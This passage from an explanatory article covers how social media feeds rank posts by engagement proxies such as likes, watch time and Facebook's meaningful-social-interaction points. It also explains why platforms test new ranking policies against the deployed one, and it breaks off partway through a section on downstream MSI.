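# Engagement Proxies in Social Media Recommendation and the Deployed Policy as a Baseline

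## How feeds are ranked by engagement and why new versions are compared with the one in use

A social media feed is a list of posts that a platform selects and orders separately for each user. Some feeds show the newest posts first, but the default feeds on large platforms put first the posts that statistical models predict the user will react to by clicking, watching, liking, replying or sharing. These recorded behaviours are usually called engagement. Platforms rank by engagement mostly because they have so much data on it. Every scroll is recorded within seconds, but the records contain almost no evidence of whether the time spent was worthwhile for the user.

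Engagement is a proxy metric, a quantity that someone measures and optimises in place of the true objective, which is whatever the optimiser is meant to achieve. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, list some of the ways engagement can fail to reflect that objective. A user may reply to a post out of anger, click on it only to find out what it is about, or keep watching addictive videos out of temptation. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) points out that engagement isn't the only input to a modern feed, but describes the feed of X (formerly Twitter) as mainly optimising for engagement signals.

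A policy is a rule that decides which items a user gets and in what order. Platforms revise their policies constantly, and they usually judge a candidate policy (the proposed replacement) by whether it does better than the deployed policy (the one now serving most users), rather than by whether it is good in absolute terms. This comparison is sensible, for reasons given below. But the platform usually knows the deployed policy's performance on the proxy very well and its performance on the true objective poorly, so a candidate that gains on the proxy may not have gained on the true objective.

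### The ranking pipeline

No platform can run its best model on every post for every user, so ranking works as a funnel. Meta (2023) described four stages in the funnel behind Explore, the part of Instagram where people discover new photos and videos.

The first stage, retrieval, narrows billions of posts to a much smaller set. Several sources each contribute hundreds of posts. Some are crude, such as a list of trending posts. The main learned source is a pair of neural networks, which engineers call two towers. One network receives only facts about the user, the other only facts about the post, and each produces a list of numbers. Training brings the two lists close together when the user is likely to engage with the post. Because a post's numbers don't depend on who is looking, the company can compute them ahead of time and, when a request arrives, look up the posts whose numbers are closest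 to the user's. The drawback is that neither network can use the history between a particular user and a particular post, which Meta says is usually the most powerful kind of input.

A lightweight model then narrows the set. It is trained to predict which posts the heavier model in the next stage would place among its top results. It therefore learns to pass on the kinds of posts that the heavier model ranks highly, and posts that would rank low seldom reach the heavier model to be scored.

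For each remaining post, the heavy model estimates the probability of several behaviours. According to Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system*, a public description last updated in June 2026, up to 1,500 items remain after retrieval and 100 after the early ranking. The description also lists dozens of predictions, including that the user will look at a post for more than five seconds, comment on it, save it, follow its author, reuse the sound of a video, or tap "Not Interested". A formula called the value model combines these probabilities into one score per post, and the scores set the order.

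Finally, a layer of rules adjusts the order. Meta says these rules remove or demote potentially harmful posts and keep one author from appearing several times in a row. Similar funnels run in places few users would think of as feeds. Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025) mentions choosing which comments to show under a post, which notifications count as important and whom to suggest tagging.

X's feed has broadly the same architecture. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reconstructs it from the code that the company published in March 2023. For each request, the system gathers roughly 1,500 posts, about half of them from accounts the user follows. A simple model narrows these down, a neural network predicts reactions to those that remain, and a weighted sum combines the predictions. The newer system that X published in 2026 uses a different prediction model but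 the same kind of sum. Some of the final rules are simple. According to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian trade-press report on the August 2026 code, X multiplies the score of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, and halves the multiplier for each further post by the same author, down to a floor of 0.25. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X withheld part of the policy, the systems that use its language model Grok to predict whether a post breaks the rules, on the ground that bad actors would exploit them.

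### The value model

In its basic form the value model is a weighted sum of predicted probabilities:

score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*p*ₖ

Each *p* is the predicted probability that this user will take a particular action on this post, and each *w* is the weight the platform gives that action. Unwelcome actions, such as asking to see less of something, get a negative weight. Meta calls the result "our approximation of the value that each media brings to a user".

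Li and Gao observe that the probabilities and the weights differ in kind. The probabilities are forecasts that engineers can check against what users went on to do, while the weights are the platform's judgment of what each reaction is worth. Engineers cannot determine from data on who commented whether a comment should count for ten likes or for one.

A small invented example shows how much depends on that judgment. People like Post A and scroll past it, while Post B gets fewer likes but more discussion.

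| | P(like) | P(comment) | P(reshare) | Score, weights 1, 10, 20 | Score, weights 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.30 | 0.115 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 + 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.54 | 0.08 |

Post B scores much higher than post A when a like has a weight of 1, a comment 10 and a reshare 20, but A scores higher when the weights are equal. The forecasts are the same in both columns, so the reversal comes entirely from the weights. If a reshare always counts twice as much as a comment, the posts tie when a comment is worth two likes. Both then score 0.14, with weights of 1, 2 and 4.

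The sum also lets one kind of reaction substitute for another. Under the first set of weights, A would overtake B if its probability of a like rose from 0.10 to above 0.34, even if its probability of a comment stayed the same. Li and Gao call this property engagement fungibility. Quick reactions can give a post the same rank as considered ones, and the platform's choice of weights determines how many quick reactions that takes.

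The weights in X's configuration multiply the predicted probabilities of behaviours such as likes and reports. Antipov reports that in the August 2026 configuration, a like has a weight of 0.5 and a report to the moderators has a weight of −234. Readers soon concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, and X's developers added a clarification the next day. The average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like, so on an average post the report term subtracts less than half of what the like term adds. Part of a weight's size makes up for the rarity of the behaviour, and the rest reflects a judgment about the behaviour's worth.

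Milli and colleagues treat the choice of weights as the central difficulty, because the designer must decide how much to rely on likes relative to clicks or shares and has no obvious way to check that decision. They propose replacing the hand-set sum with an estimate of the probability that a user values an item, given everything the user did with it, and they tried this on Twitter. To connect "value" to something observable, they assume that users do not value posts on which they click "See less often". Their method still relies on the designer's judgment, but puts it into one explicit assumption.

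Platforms adjust the weights frequently, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* Li and Gao record that X's weight on a reply fell from 13.5 in the 2023 code to 5 in the August 2026 code. In *Bayesian Optimization for Policy Search via Online-Offline Experimentation*, Letham and Bakshy (2019), writing at Facebook, treat the weights and rules of the value model as the ranking policy. On that view, every new setting of the weights is a new candidate policy, and the company needs a way to decide between it and the deployed one.

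### The A/B test

That way is the A/B test. The platform assigns users at random to two groups, serves one group the deployed policy and the other the candidate, and compares what happens. The estimate of the candidate's effect is the difference between the group averages:

estimated effect = (mean outcome under the candidate policy) − (mean outcome under the deployed policy)

The outcome can be anything the company records per user, such as minutes per day or the share of people who come back next week. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in every respect except the policy, so a difference too large for chance must come from the policy. Statisticians express the role of chance with a 95% interval, a range built so that in 95 of 100 such experiments it would contain the true effect. For large groups the interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where

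standard error = √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂)

and *s* is the standard deviation (the spread of the outcome between users) and *n* the number of users in each group.

When companies run such tests, Castells and Jannach (2023) write in *Recommender Systems*, the current system serves as the control, the challenger gets a fraction of the traffic, and the winner becomes or remains the working version. Users don't know which version they have. A test typically lasts some weeks, until the difference is statistically significant or the company decides not to wait any longer. A large platform runs hundreds of tests at once, but capacity is still scarce. Letham and Bakshy write that a single test can need millions of users because the effects are small compared with the ordinary variation between people. Teams therefore reject most ideas beforehand using recorded data, even though Castells and Jannach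 note that results on recorded data often correlate weakly or not at all with results on live users.

Companies also rarely base the decision on one metric. Alongside the metric that a team wants to raise, it can name guardrail metrics, which a candidate must not worsen by more than a set amount. Meta doesn't use the term, but its automatic procedure for tuning Explore's parameters takes in the parameters, a goal metric and "regression thresholds" for other metrics, then searches for the best setting within those limits. Letham and Bakshy give the example of a Facebook News Feed team that maximises a measure of meaningful interactions subject to constraints on other engagement and on the health of the wider system. Under such a rule, the candidate launches if its estimated effect on the goal is positive and its effect on each guardrail is no worse than −*c*, where *c* is a tolerance set separately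 for each guardrail. A cautious company would require the whole 95% interval to stay above −*c*, while a lenient one would require only that no harm be statistically significant, which is a much weaker test when the guardrail is noisy.

### Why the deployed policy is the baseline

There are four reasons, some stronger than others, for a company to compare its candidates with the deployed policy rather than with an alternative such as a newest-first feed or a fixed standard of quality.

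The most obvious reason to compare new versions with the deployed policy is that its results come from live traffic. Millions of people already use it, so nobody has to model how users would behave under it.

The deployed policy is also what users will get if the company does nothing. The difference between the candidate and it is therefore the effect of adopting the candidate. A comparison with a newest-first feed is interesting, but it doesn't much help a product team choose between two sets of weights.

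Logged data give another reason to compare new policies with the deployed one. The deployed policy chose the posts that users saw, so the recorded reactions, and the prediction models trained on them, are most informative about policies that choose similar posts. Letham and Bakshy tested batches of 20 policies both in live tests and in a simple simulator that replays user sessions under changed weights and adds up the predicted reactions. The two sets of results rose and fell together, but the gaps between them grew as outcomes moved away from the status quo. The simulator also tended to overstate the size of effects, probably because it is hard to model how people divide their limited time and attention. Statisticians have better methods than plain replay for judging a candidate from logs, known as off-policy evaluation. Castells and Jannach warn, however, that logs carry the biases of the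 recommender that produced them, which means that they contain the least data about policies that would break with present practice.

Finally, a difference between groups is easier to estimate than an absolute level because errors shared by both groups cancel. If a public holiday adds two minutes to everyone's daily time on the app, the difference between the groups stays the same. Similarly, if contented users are more likely to answer a survey, measured satisfaction may be five points too high, but the difference is still correct as long as the error is the same in both groups. Random noise does not cancel. For groups of equal size, the difference between two independent averages has a standard error about 1.4 times that of either average alone. The survey error also fails to cancel if the candidate policy changes who answers, for example by driving discontented users off the app.

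All four considerations are about measurement and convenience, and none is a reason to think the deployed policy is good. If the deployed policy is bad, a candidate can outperform it and still be bad.

### Precise on the proxy, vague on the objective

The more serious limit is that these advantages apply mainly to outcomes the platform records for everyone. In a hypothetical A/B test with a million users per group, people average 30.0 minutes a day in the app under the deployed policy and 30.3 under the candidate, with a standard deviation of 40 minutes. The company also asks some users whether they are satisfied with their feed and gets 2,000 answers per group.

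| Invented results | Deployed policy | Candidate policy | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per day (1,000,000 users per group) | 30.0 | 30.3 | +0.3 | +0.19 to +0.41 |
| Satisfied users (2,000 answers per group) | 62.0% | 61.6% | −0.4 points | −3.4 to +2.6 points |

Time spent clearly rose, by one per cent. This gain is far smaller than the spread between users, but a million people per group are enough to distinguish it from chance. The effect on satisfaction is still very uncertain. The data are compatible with anything from a loss of three points, which would be disastrous for most products, to a gain of two and a half.

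The second row doesn't rule out a drop in satisfaction, though a team eager to launch may well read it as "no effect". Suppose satisfaction is a guardrail with a tolerance of one point. The candidate passes under the lenient rule because the loss isn't significant, but it fails under the cautious rule because the interval reaches well below −1. To narrow the interval to 0.4 points on either side, the company would need about 113,000 answers per group, more than fifty times as many as it has.

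Small losses can also add up. If ten successive launches each had a true effect of −0.4 points, satisfaction would fall from 62% to 58%, yet each test of this size would be unlikely to detect the loss. Each launch makes the slightly worse policy the new baseline, so the next test starts from the lower level. A company can detect this decline by keeping a holdout, a group of users who stay on an older policy for months, but it has to measure satisfaction precisely in that group too.

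### Goodhart's law, and whose objective

Minutes and satisfaction may not always move together, so the table's precise row for minutes may not be a reliable substitute for its imprecise row for satisfaction. The standard reason for doubt is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. He wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. The law is popularly restated as saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

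In a feed this can happen in two ways. Suppose that people mostly comment on posts they care about. First, a policy that ranks by predicted comments searches millions of posts for those with the highest predictions, and these include posts that draw comments for other reasons, such as outrage. Second, people who write posts notice what gets shown and write more of it. Either way, the link between comments and interest weakens because the platform used it for ranking. Milli and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in their own method, since users of a system long optimised for clicks may click more for reasons unrelated to greater value. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a Stanford-led study that similarly found that X's feed treats outrage as if it were interest.

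Goodhart's law describes a tendency, and many gains in engagement also benefit users, as when a better model stops recommending football to people who have never watched a match. Reward hacking occurs when a company optimizes the proxy so far that the true objective falls below its level under the deployed policy. The law does not specify how much optimization that takes.

It also leaves open whose objective is the true one, and feeds have at least three candidates. The user's objective is a feed they would endorse on reflection, even if they tap on other things in the moment. The company's is revenue, growth and users who don't leave. Castells and Jannach similarly distinguish a recommender's value to consumers, such as relief from information overload, from its value to the provider, such as sales or customer retention. Society's objective includes the interests of people who may never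 have opened the app, such as those affected by a false rumour about an election. The extra 0.3 minutes in the example are probably good for a company that sells advertising. They could mean that the feed is slightly better for the user or just slightly harder to put down, and they provide hardly any evidence about the effect on society.

Adjusting the usual ranking controls may do little to serve a social objective. Li and Gao simulated X's 2023 ranking, calibrating the simulation on posts about the 2024 US election, and measured how much exposure went to posts linking to low-credibility sources. Changing the value model's weights did little to reduce the advantage of these posts and sometimes widened it. Holding back any post until the model predicted enough replies and quotations, regardless of predicted likes, reduced the advantage without reducing engagement. These results come from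 a simulation, and the credibility of a source is only a proxy for the truth of a post.

The result would be hard to confirm on live users with an ordinary A/B test. Such a test compares people who got one policy with people who got the other, but a rumour that spreads in the first group soon reaches the second, where it counts towards the baseline.

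## YouTube: from clicks to watch time to satisfaction surveys

YouTube has changed its main proxy several times and published some of its reasons, so its history can be used to test whether each new proxy comes closer to the true objective. The objective YouTube usually names is the viewer's goal of finding videos worth watching. It also mentions its own interest in advertising revenue in the same statements, and most of the changes plausibly served both goals.

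### 2012: fewer views, longer viewing

Cristos Goodrow, the engineer who took charge of YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011, described the first change in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*. His team had trained the recommendation system to maximise clicks, and view counts rose sharply. But someone looking for footage of a fight might click on a picture of a punch and find a man in his living room talking about the fight. The viewer would then keep trying other videos, and each disappointing one still counted as a view.

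YouTube's team concluded that time spent watching a video was better evidence of its value than a click. On 15 March 2012, YouTube made watch time the deciding factor in its recommendations, and views fell by about 20% in a day.

YouTube explained the change to creators that August in a post called *Why We Focus on Watch Time*. It wanted its suggestions to lengthen the whole viewing session, including whatever people watched after the suggested video, so a creator gained nothing by shortening a video to get more viewers to the end. YouTube's reasons were that people who watch more are probably happier with what they find, creators get more engaged audiences, and there are more opportunities to earn revenue. In October it began to rank search results by watch time too, after an experiment whose result it summarised as "less clicking, more watching".

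YouTube's staff accepted that the new policy would reduce views, after what Business Insider calls countless meetings. Some creators discovered the drop when their income fell, and one told Goodrow that he would have to go back to work.

Sources disagree about whether total viewing time rose. YouTube wrote that it increased immediately across the site. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reported that it had fallen along with views, while the average per video had risen from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95. If views fall by 20%, the average has to rise by 25% to keep the total level, and Softpedia's figures give a rise of only 17%. Business Insider cites a much larger increase, from one minute to four within about a year. These figures can't all describe the same quantity. YouTube's claim is more credible because it had the full logs, but it published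 only the direction of the change.

Even an undisputed rise in watch time would show only that a policy designed to increase it had done so. The better evidence that viewers benefited is that videos with misleading titles lost out. A click on such a video is clearly a poor sign of satisfaction, and its watch time is short because misled viewers leave within seconds. Goodrow also said that as many people as before kept visiting the site, which at least suggests that the change didn't drive them away.

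### 2016: predicting minutes per impression

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington et al., 2016) described a neural network that ranks videos by expected watch time per impression. An impression is one display of a recommended video to a user, whether or not the user clicks on it.

The network uses logistic regression, which normally learns the odds of a click, meaning the number of clicked impressions divided by the number of unclicked ones. The engineers changed how much each training example counts. A clicked impression counts in proportion to the time the user then spent watching, and an unclicked one counts once. If a video has *N* impressions and *k* clicks, and the viewers who clicked watched for *T*₁, …, *T*ₖ minutes, the network learns

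weighted odds = (*T*₁ + … + *T*ₖ) / (*N* − *k*)

The quantity YouTube wants has the same numerator, but divides it by all *N* impressions. If *p* = *k*/*N* is the share of impressions that lead to a click, then

weighted odds = (average watch time per impression) / (1 − *p*)

and the two nearly agree as long as clicks are rare. *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* derives the same approximation from the probabilities. The network's raw output is the logarithm of the odds, so YouTube applies the exponential function to turn it back into minutes.

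Two invented videos show the effect on the ranking:

| | Clicks per 1,000 impressions | Average minutes per click | Minutes per impression | Weighted odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading title | 100 | 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.056 |
| Accurate title | 20 | 5 | 0.100 | 0.102 |

The misleading video scores five times as high as the accurate one when ranked by clicks, but the accurate one scores nearly twice as high when ranked by the weighted odds. The odds approximate watch time less closely as clicks become more common. If 30% of impressions led to a click, the odds would overstate watch time by 43%. This gives videos with high click rates a small advantage they would not have if ranked by watch time alone.

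When the engineers chose this training target, they accepted that click-through rate could fall. Covington and Adams give no figure for the clicks lost. The target also has a weakness that better prediction can't fix. Someone who abandons an hour-long documentary after ten minutes adds more watch time than someone who watches all of a three-minute repair guide and fixes the tap.

### 2019: separate predictions, combined by hand

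A later YouTube ranker tried to deal with this by predicting satisfaction as well as engagement. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) counts clicks and time spent as engagement, and likes, ratings and dismissals as satisfaction. One large network predicts all of these behaviours. It contains several smaller networks, called experts, and learns how much to rely on each expert when predicting each behaviour. The model can therefore use what clicks and likes have in common without treating them as the same thing.

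The system then combines the predictions by weighted multiplication, instead of the weighted sum that Meta and X use. With only two predictions, *m* for expected minutes and *q* for the probability of a like, a score of this kind would be

score = *m*ᵃ × *q*ᵇ

where the exponents *a* and *b* are the weights. Suppose video X has an expected watch time of 10 minutes and a 2% chance of a like, while Y has 8 minutes and 4%. If *a* is 1, Y ranks first only when *b* is above 0.32. With any smaller weight X wins, although viewers are twice as likely to like Y. A platform can thus include satisfaction in its formula and still rank mostly by time.

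Kumthekar and colleagues say that they tuned the weights by hand for the best performance on both engagement and satisfaction, but they don't publish the weights or say how much engagement they would give up for a given gain in satisfaction. Either could outweigh the other, depending on the weights the ranking team chose.

The ranker also corrects for screen position. People click on the first recommendation partly because it is first, so a model that learns from those clicks will favour whatever the deployed policy already puts at the top. To prevent this, the engineers train a small second network alongside the main one, give it each video's position, and add its output to the main network's prediction. The small network can then account for the effect of position, while the main network learns how useful the video is. With this method, the engineers don't need to shuffle recommendations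 at random to measure the effect of position, but it doesn't show how users would react to a video that the deployed policy never showed them.

### Correcting for the deployed policy's choices

In *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (2018), Chen, Beutel and colleagues used REINFORCE at YouTube's retrieval stage. REINFORCE is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that makes a recommendation more likely if high rewards followed it. The reward reflected users' activity over the next 4 to 10 hours, and a video that a user saw but didn't click received no reward.

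A video can collect a lot of reward just because the deployed policy shows it often. In one of the paper's simulations, ten items have rewards from 1 to 10, and the deployed policy chooses the worst item 10 times in 55 and the best only once. Without a correction, the new policy learns to choose each item in proportion to its reward multiplied by how often the deployed policy chose it, so it picks the best item less than 5% of the time. Its average reward is 5.5, which would easily beat the deployed policy's 4 in an A/B test, even though always choosing the best item would earn 10.

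The correction is importance weighting, which weights each logged example by the new policy's probability of making that recommendation divided by the old policy's. YouTube's logs come from several recommenders, some outside the team's control, so the team trained a second output of the network to estimate the old probabilities. They also capped the weights at about 20, because otherwise a few examples with very large weights could dominate the training. Raising the cap to about 148 reduced watch time by 0.52%.

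A second correction accounts for YouTube recommending many videos at once. The standard method keeps raising the probability of the single best video until almost none is left for the second best. The top-K version multiplies each update by *K*(1 − π)^(*K*−1), where π is the video's current probability and *K* is roughly the number of videos on offer. This shrinks the updates for a video once it is likely to appear somewhere on the page, which leaves room for other videos to gain probability. With *K* = 16, as in the live test, the multiplier is close to 16 for a video with almost no probability, about 3 at a probability of 10%, and below 0.1 at 30%.

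The team tested these changes on YouTube one after another:

| Change tested against the deployed policy | Watch time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling for 5% of users, with the results used in training | +0.07% | no figure given |
| Importance weighting | no significant change | +0.53% |
| Top-K correction | +0.85% | −0.16% |

Each improvement became part of the deployed policy before the next test, so Chen and colleagues warn that later results can't be compared with the earlier system.

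The paper interprets the last two rows differently. When people viewed more videos but watch time stayed flat, it takes this as a sign of more enjoyment. When people viewed slightly fewer videos for longer, it treats that as an improvement too. Either interpretation may be correct, but a team that decides afterwards which measure matters can justify most mixed results. The experiments focused on watch time, so the team evidently considered the top-K policy's loss of views acceptable. The paper discusses improving satisfaction, but it says that clicks or watch time indicate satisfaction, and it reports no survey results.

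Importance weighting did help less popular videos, nearly tripling the share of nominations from outside the top ranks. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) extends the approach from single recommendations to sequences.

### Predicting answers that most viewers never give

In *On YouTube's recommendation system*, a 2021 post for YouTube, Goodrow explained that the company also surveys viewers, asking them to rate a video from one to five stars. YouTube counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Since most viewers don't answer, engineers train a model on the available answers to predict everyone else's ratings. They test its predictions against answers left out of the training data.

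Goodrow doesn't give the ranking formula, but a simple version would multiply expected minutes by the probability of a high rating. A video with 20 expected minutes and a 40% chance of a high rating would score 8, so it would rank below a video with 10 expected minutes and a 90% chance, which would score 9. A policy like this could reduce total watch time, as long as it mainly cut minutes that people rated poorly. YouTube determined which minutes those were by setting the threshold for a high rating at four stars.

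Checking the model against held-back answers does not reveal response bias, because those answers also come from people who chose to respond. Suppose half of a video's viewers are satisfied, and 4% of the satisfied viewers answer the survey but 2% of the others do. Two-thirds of the answers will then be favourable. The model will learn to predict that figure, and the held-back answers will match it. This could distort the ranking if disappointed viewers are more likely to answer the survey for some videos than for others.

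The wording of the survey question matters too. Goodrow describes staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. He might have given each video four stars and still regretted the evening. A rating of one video can't easily capture what the viewer would rather have done with the time.

Survey answers are also scarce, which Kumthekar and colleagues attribute to the cost of collecting explicit feedback. For a new video with hardly any ratings, a model has to predict answers from people's behaviour and from similar videos, so its predictions may add little to clicks and watch time. Behaviour is ambiguous as well. Tubefilter (2021) reported, based on Goodrow's answers to creators, that some people watch only small parts of videos and YouTube's systems still count them as satisfied.

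Even a perfect survey would measure only the viewer's objective. Goodrow acknowledges that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but says that YouTube doesn't want to recommend it. Human evaluators rate the quality of information in videos, and a model extends their ratings to the rest of the site. YouTube then demotes "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, because it puts its view of society's interest ahead of viewers' watch time and stated satisfaction. When the demotions began in 2019, US watch time on borderline videos recommended from channels that viewers didn't subscribe to fell by 70%.

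YouTube may not have lost much watch time overall by demoting tabloid-style videos. Goodrow writes that total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with having no limits.

### YouTube's stated objectives in 2026

*Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2024) describes a YouTube system that learns how to combine the behaviour predictions instead of using hand-set weights. The system chooses a whole list of videos to maximise long-term satisfaction, and a constraint method keeps the trade-offs between objectives stable. People still have to define satisfaction, set the constraints and find current measures that can serve as proxies for satisfaction months later.

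These papers describe past systems, and YouTube has not published its current formula. In February 2026, the help page *YouTube's Recommendation System* listed two goals, to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to maximise their long-term satisfaction. Todd Beaupré, YouTube's senior director of growth and discovery, similarly described the objective as long-term user value in an interview that the marketing trade publication PPC Land covered in September 2026. He said this value depends on whether people return and feel that YouTube has met their expectations. He also said that no metric is a good indicator on its own, and that the weight of each varies between people and even for the same person. For example, viewing time may matter more on a television and likes more on a phone. He added that YouTube doesn't assume all viewing time is valuable, since a viewer may keep watching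 for something that never comes.

### Was satisfaction still secondary?

Watch time arguably still decided a good deal. Beaupré said that YouTube would not have shipped a redesign of the desktop homepage if the redesign had reduced viewership, which in effect made viewership a guardrail metric. PPC Land notes that YouTube's tool for testing video titles, introduced in December 2025, picks the winner by watch time per impression, the same quantity that the 2016 network predicted. According to another PPC Land report, Google's chief business officer said on an October 2025 earnings call that the recommendation systems had driven "robust watch time growth".

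Another example from Beaupré's interview shows how survey responses and clicks can conflict. Survey respondents said they saw the same recommendations too often, so YouTube tested a limit of eight showings per video. But people sometimes click on a later showing, which Beaupré said complicated the case for a limit. He didn't say how the test affected satisfaction or whether YouTube adopted the limit.

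YouTube's defenders can reasonably reply that people who regret their time on a site may stop visiting, so a company has a commercial reason to care about satisfaction. A fall in viewership can also mean that a product has become worse, and a company can use viewership as a guardrail while aiming for something else.

The two accounts disagree about what YouTube would do with a candidate change that raised surveyed satisfaction but reduced total watch time. None of these papers and statements describes such a launch. In 2012 the company traded views for minutes of watch time, which also gave it more room for advertising, and limiting tabloid videos increased watch time. The interests of viewers and the company may often coincide, or YouTube may mostly launch changes that serve both.

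On the available evidence, the case that YouTube's proxy moved closer to what viewers want is stronger for the switch from clicks to watch time than for the addition of surveys, because the switch penalised videos that deceived viewers. Surveys should be closer still, since they ask for a judgment that minutes watched can't supply, but their influence depends on weights that YouTube keeps private. Outside audits can't easily recover those weights. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022) recorded how the homepage changed after videos were played, but without access to the underlying algorithm. This kind of audit can reveal a political slant in the recommendations, but not how many minutes of viewing YouTube would give up for a more satisfied viewer.

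## Facebook: meaningful social interactions and the decision to launch

Some of Facebook's weights are public, unlike YouTube's. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook (now Meta), gave Congress a large collection of the company's internal documents, which journalists later obtained. They contain weights, experiment results and staff notes about why executives accepted or rejected particular changes. They help show what a company does with a candidate policy that looks better for users or society but lowers engagement, a question YouTube's papers leave open.

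### A new goal for News Feed

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the product managers of News Feed, Facebook's main feed, would now aim to help people interact with friends and family rather than find relevant content. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes both the public and the internal reasons for the change. Zuckerberg cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with one another. He expected time on Facebook and some measures of engagement to fall, but thought the remaining time would be more valuable.

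Facebook's other motive, which it publicised less, was that comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017. For years, people had also been writing fewer posts about their own lives. Data scientists never established the cause, though they concluded that video and other professionally made content probably contributed. Staff feared that users might eventually leave altogether. An employee in an internal training video connected this fear to the reason Facebook gave publicly: "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

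Facebook built a metric called meaningful social interactions (MSI) and reordered News Feed to produce as much of it as possible. Hagey and Horwitz report these points from the internal documents:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

The company then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people interacting were friends, strangers or members of the same group.

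In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook to complain about a BuzzFeed post mocking white people, which had received 16,000 comments and 13,000 shares. Many of the commenters were criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. If every comment counted as significant and every share came without text, the post earned 545,000 points before the multipliers, the same as 545,000 likes. A long insult could earn the same 30 points as a message of condolence. Staff later planned to stop bullying and engagement bait from counting towards MSI, according to *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, a guide to the leaked documents by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin.

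According to an internal note from December 2017, described in a CNN report carried by KVIA, staff assembled the first version of MSI in just over a month. They used surveys of users to help set the weights and ran three tests before the launch. A Facebook spokeswoman replied that MSI wasn't a "sea change", because ranking already took likes, comments and shares into account. She also said that a significant amount of research had led to it.

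### Did the change work?

Ranking posts by meaningful social interactions mostly worked for the company. Tests in August 2018 showed that time spent had fallen, as Facebook predicted, but that the decline in comments had slowed and the number of people using Facebook each day had mostly improved. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances.

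The evidence on users' own objective is less favourable. In repeated surveys that summer, many people felt their feeds had become worse. Hagey and Horwitz mention no comparison group, so these surveys can't separate the effect of the ranking from everything else that happened to Facebook that year. The MSI results can't show whether the ranking served users either, because Facebook, like YouTube with watch time, judged the new ranking by the metric it was designed to raise.

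Publishers and political parties also changed what they wrote. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated it had gone from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative because of the new ranking. Parties in Spain said harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. An A/B test would largely miss this effect, because users on the deployed policy also receive the nastier posts.

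These reports come from people with something to gain. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018, and a political party may prefer to blame an algorithm for its own negativity. Still, Facebook's data scientists found the complaints credible enough to warn in a memo that the approach had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news.

Facebook's reply concentrated on polarisation. In an internal memo, Facebook told staff that the evidence didn't support treating social media as the primary cause of polarisation, since it began rising in the US decades before social media and has fallen in some countries where social media use is high. That is a reasonable answer to the charge that Facebook divided the world, but polarisation trends by country are weak evidence about the data scientists' narrower charge that the ranking rewarded outrage.

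### The angry reaction

*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that, starting in 2017, Facebook gave each emoji reaction, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like, on the theory that a reaction showed a stronger emotional response.

That may be true, but it doesn't show whether the user wants more of the same. Zuckerberg had told a user who wanted a "dislike" button to use the angry face. Anyone who followed his advice added five times as much to the post's ranking score as someone who liked it.

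By November 2019, internal researchers had found that angry, "haha" and "wow" reactions were more common on political and health misinformation than on other political and health posts, according to a study quoted by Canal Meio. The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show* reports that Facebook considered reducing the weights in 2019 but dropped the idea at the last moment. It reduced them to 1.5 likes in 2020. Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* notes that Facebook later set the angry reaction's weight to zero, while love and sad reactions still counted for more than a like.

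Suppose one post has 100 likes and 40 angry reactions, and another has 200 likes, with each like worth one point. At the original weight of five points per angry reaction, the first post scores 300 and ranks above the second. At a weight of 1.5 it scores 160, and at zero it scores 100, so in both cases it ranks below the second.

Nieman Lab (2021) reports that after Facebook set the angry weight to zero, people saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook didn't change. In this case a candidate policy could be better for society without measurably reducing engagement, yet Facebook took about three years to adopt it. Lars Backstrom, its vice president of engineering, said that people exploit any optimisation, and that the company employs an integrity team to find and reduce such problems.

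### Credit for what happens further down the chain

Another part of the formula, called downstream MSI, caused more disagreement inside the company. It ranked a post higher in a user's feed if the model predicted that other people would comment on or share the post as it passed along a chain of reshares.

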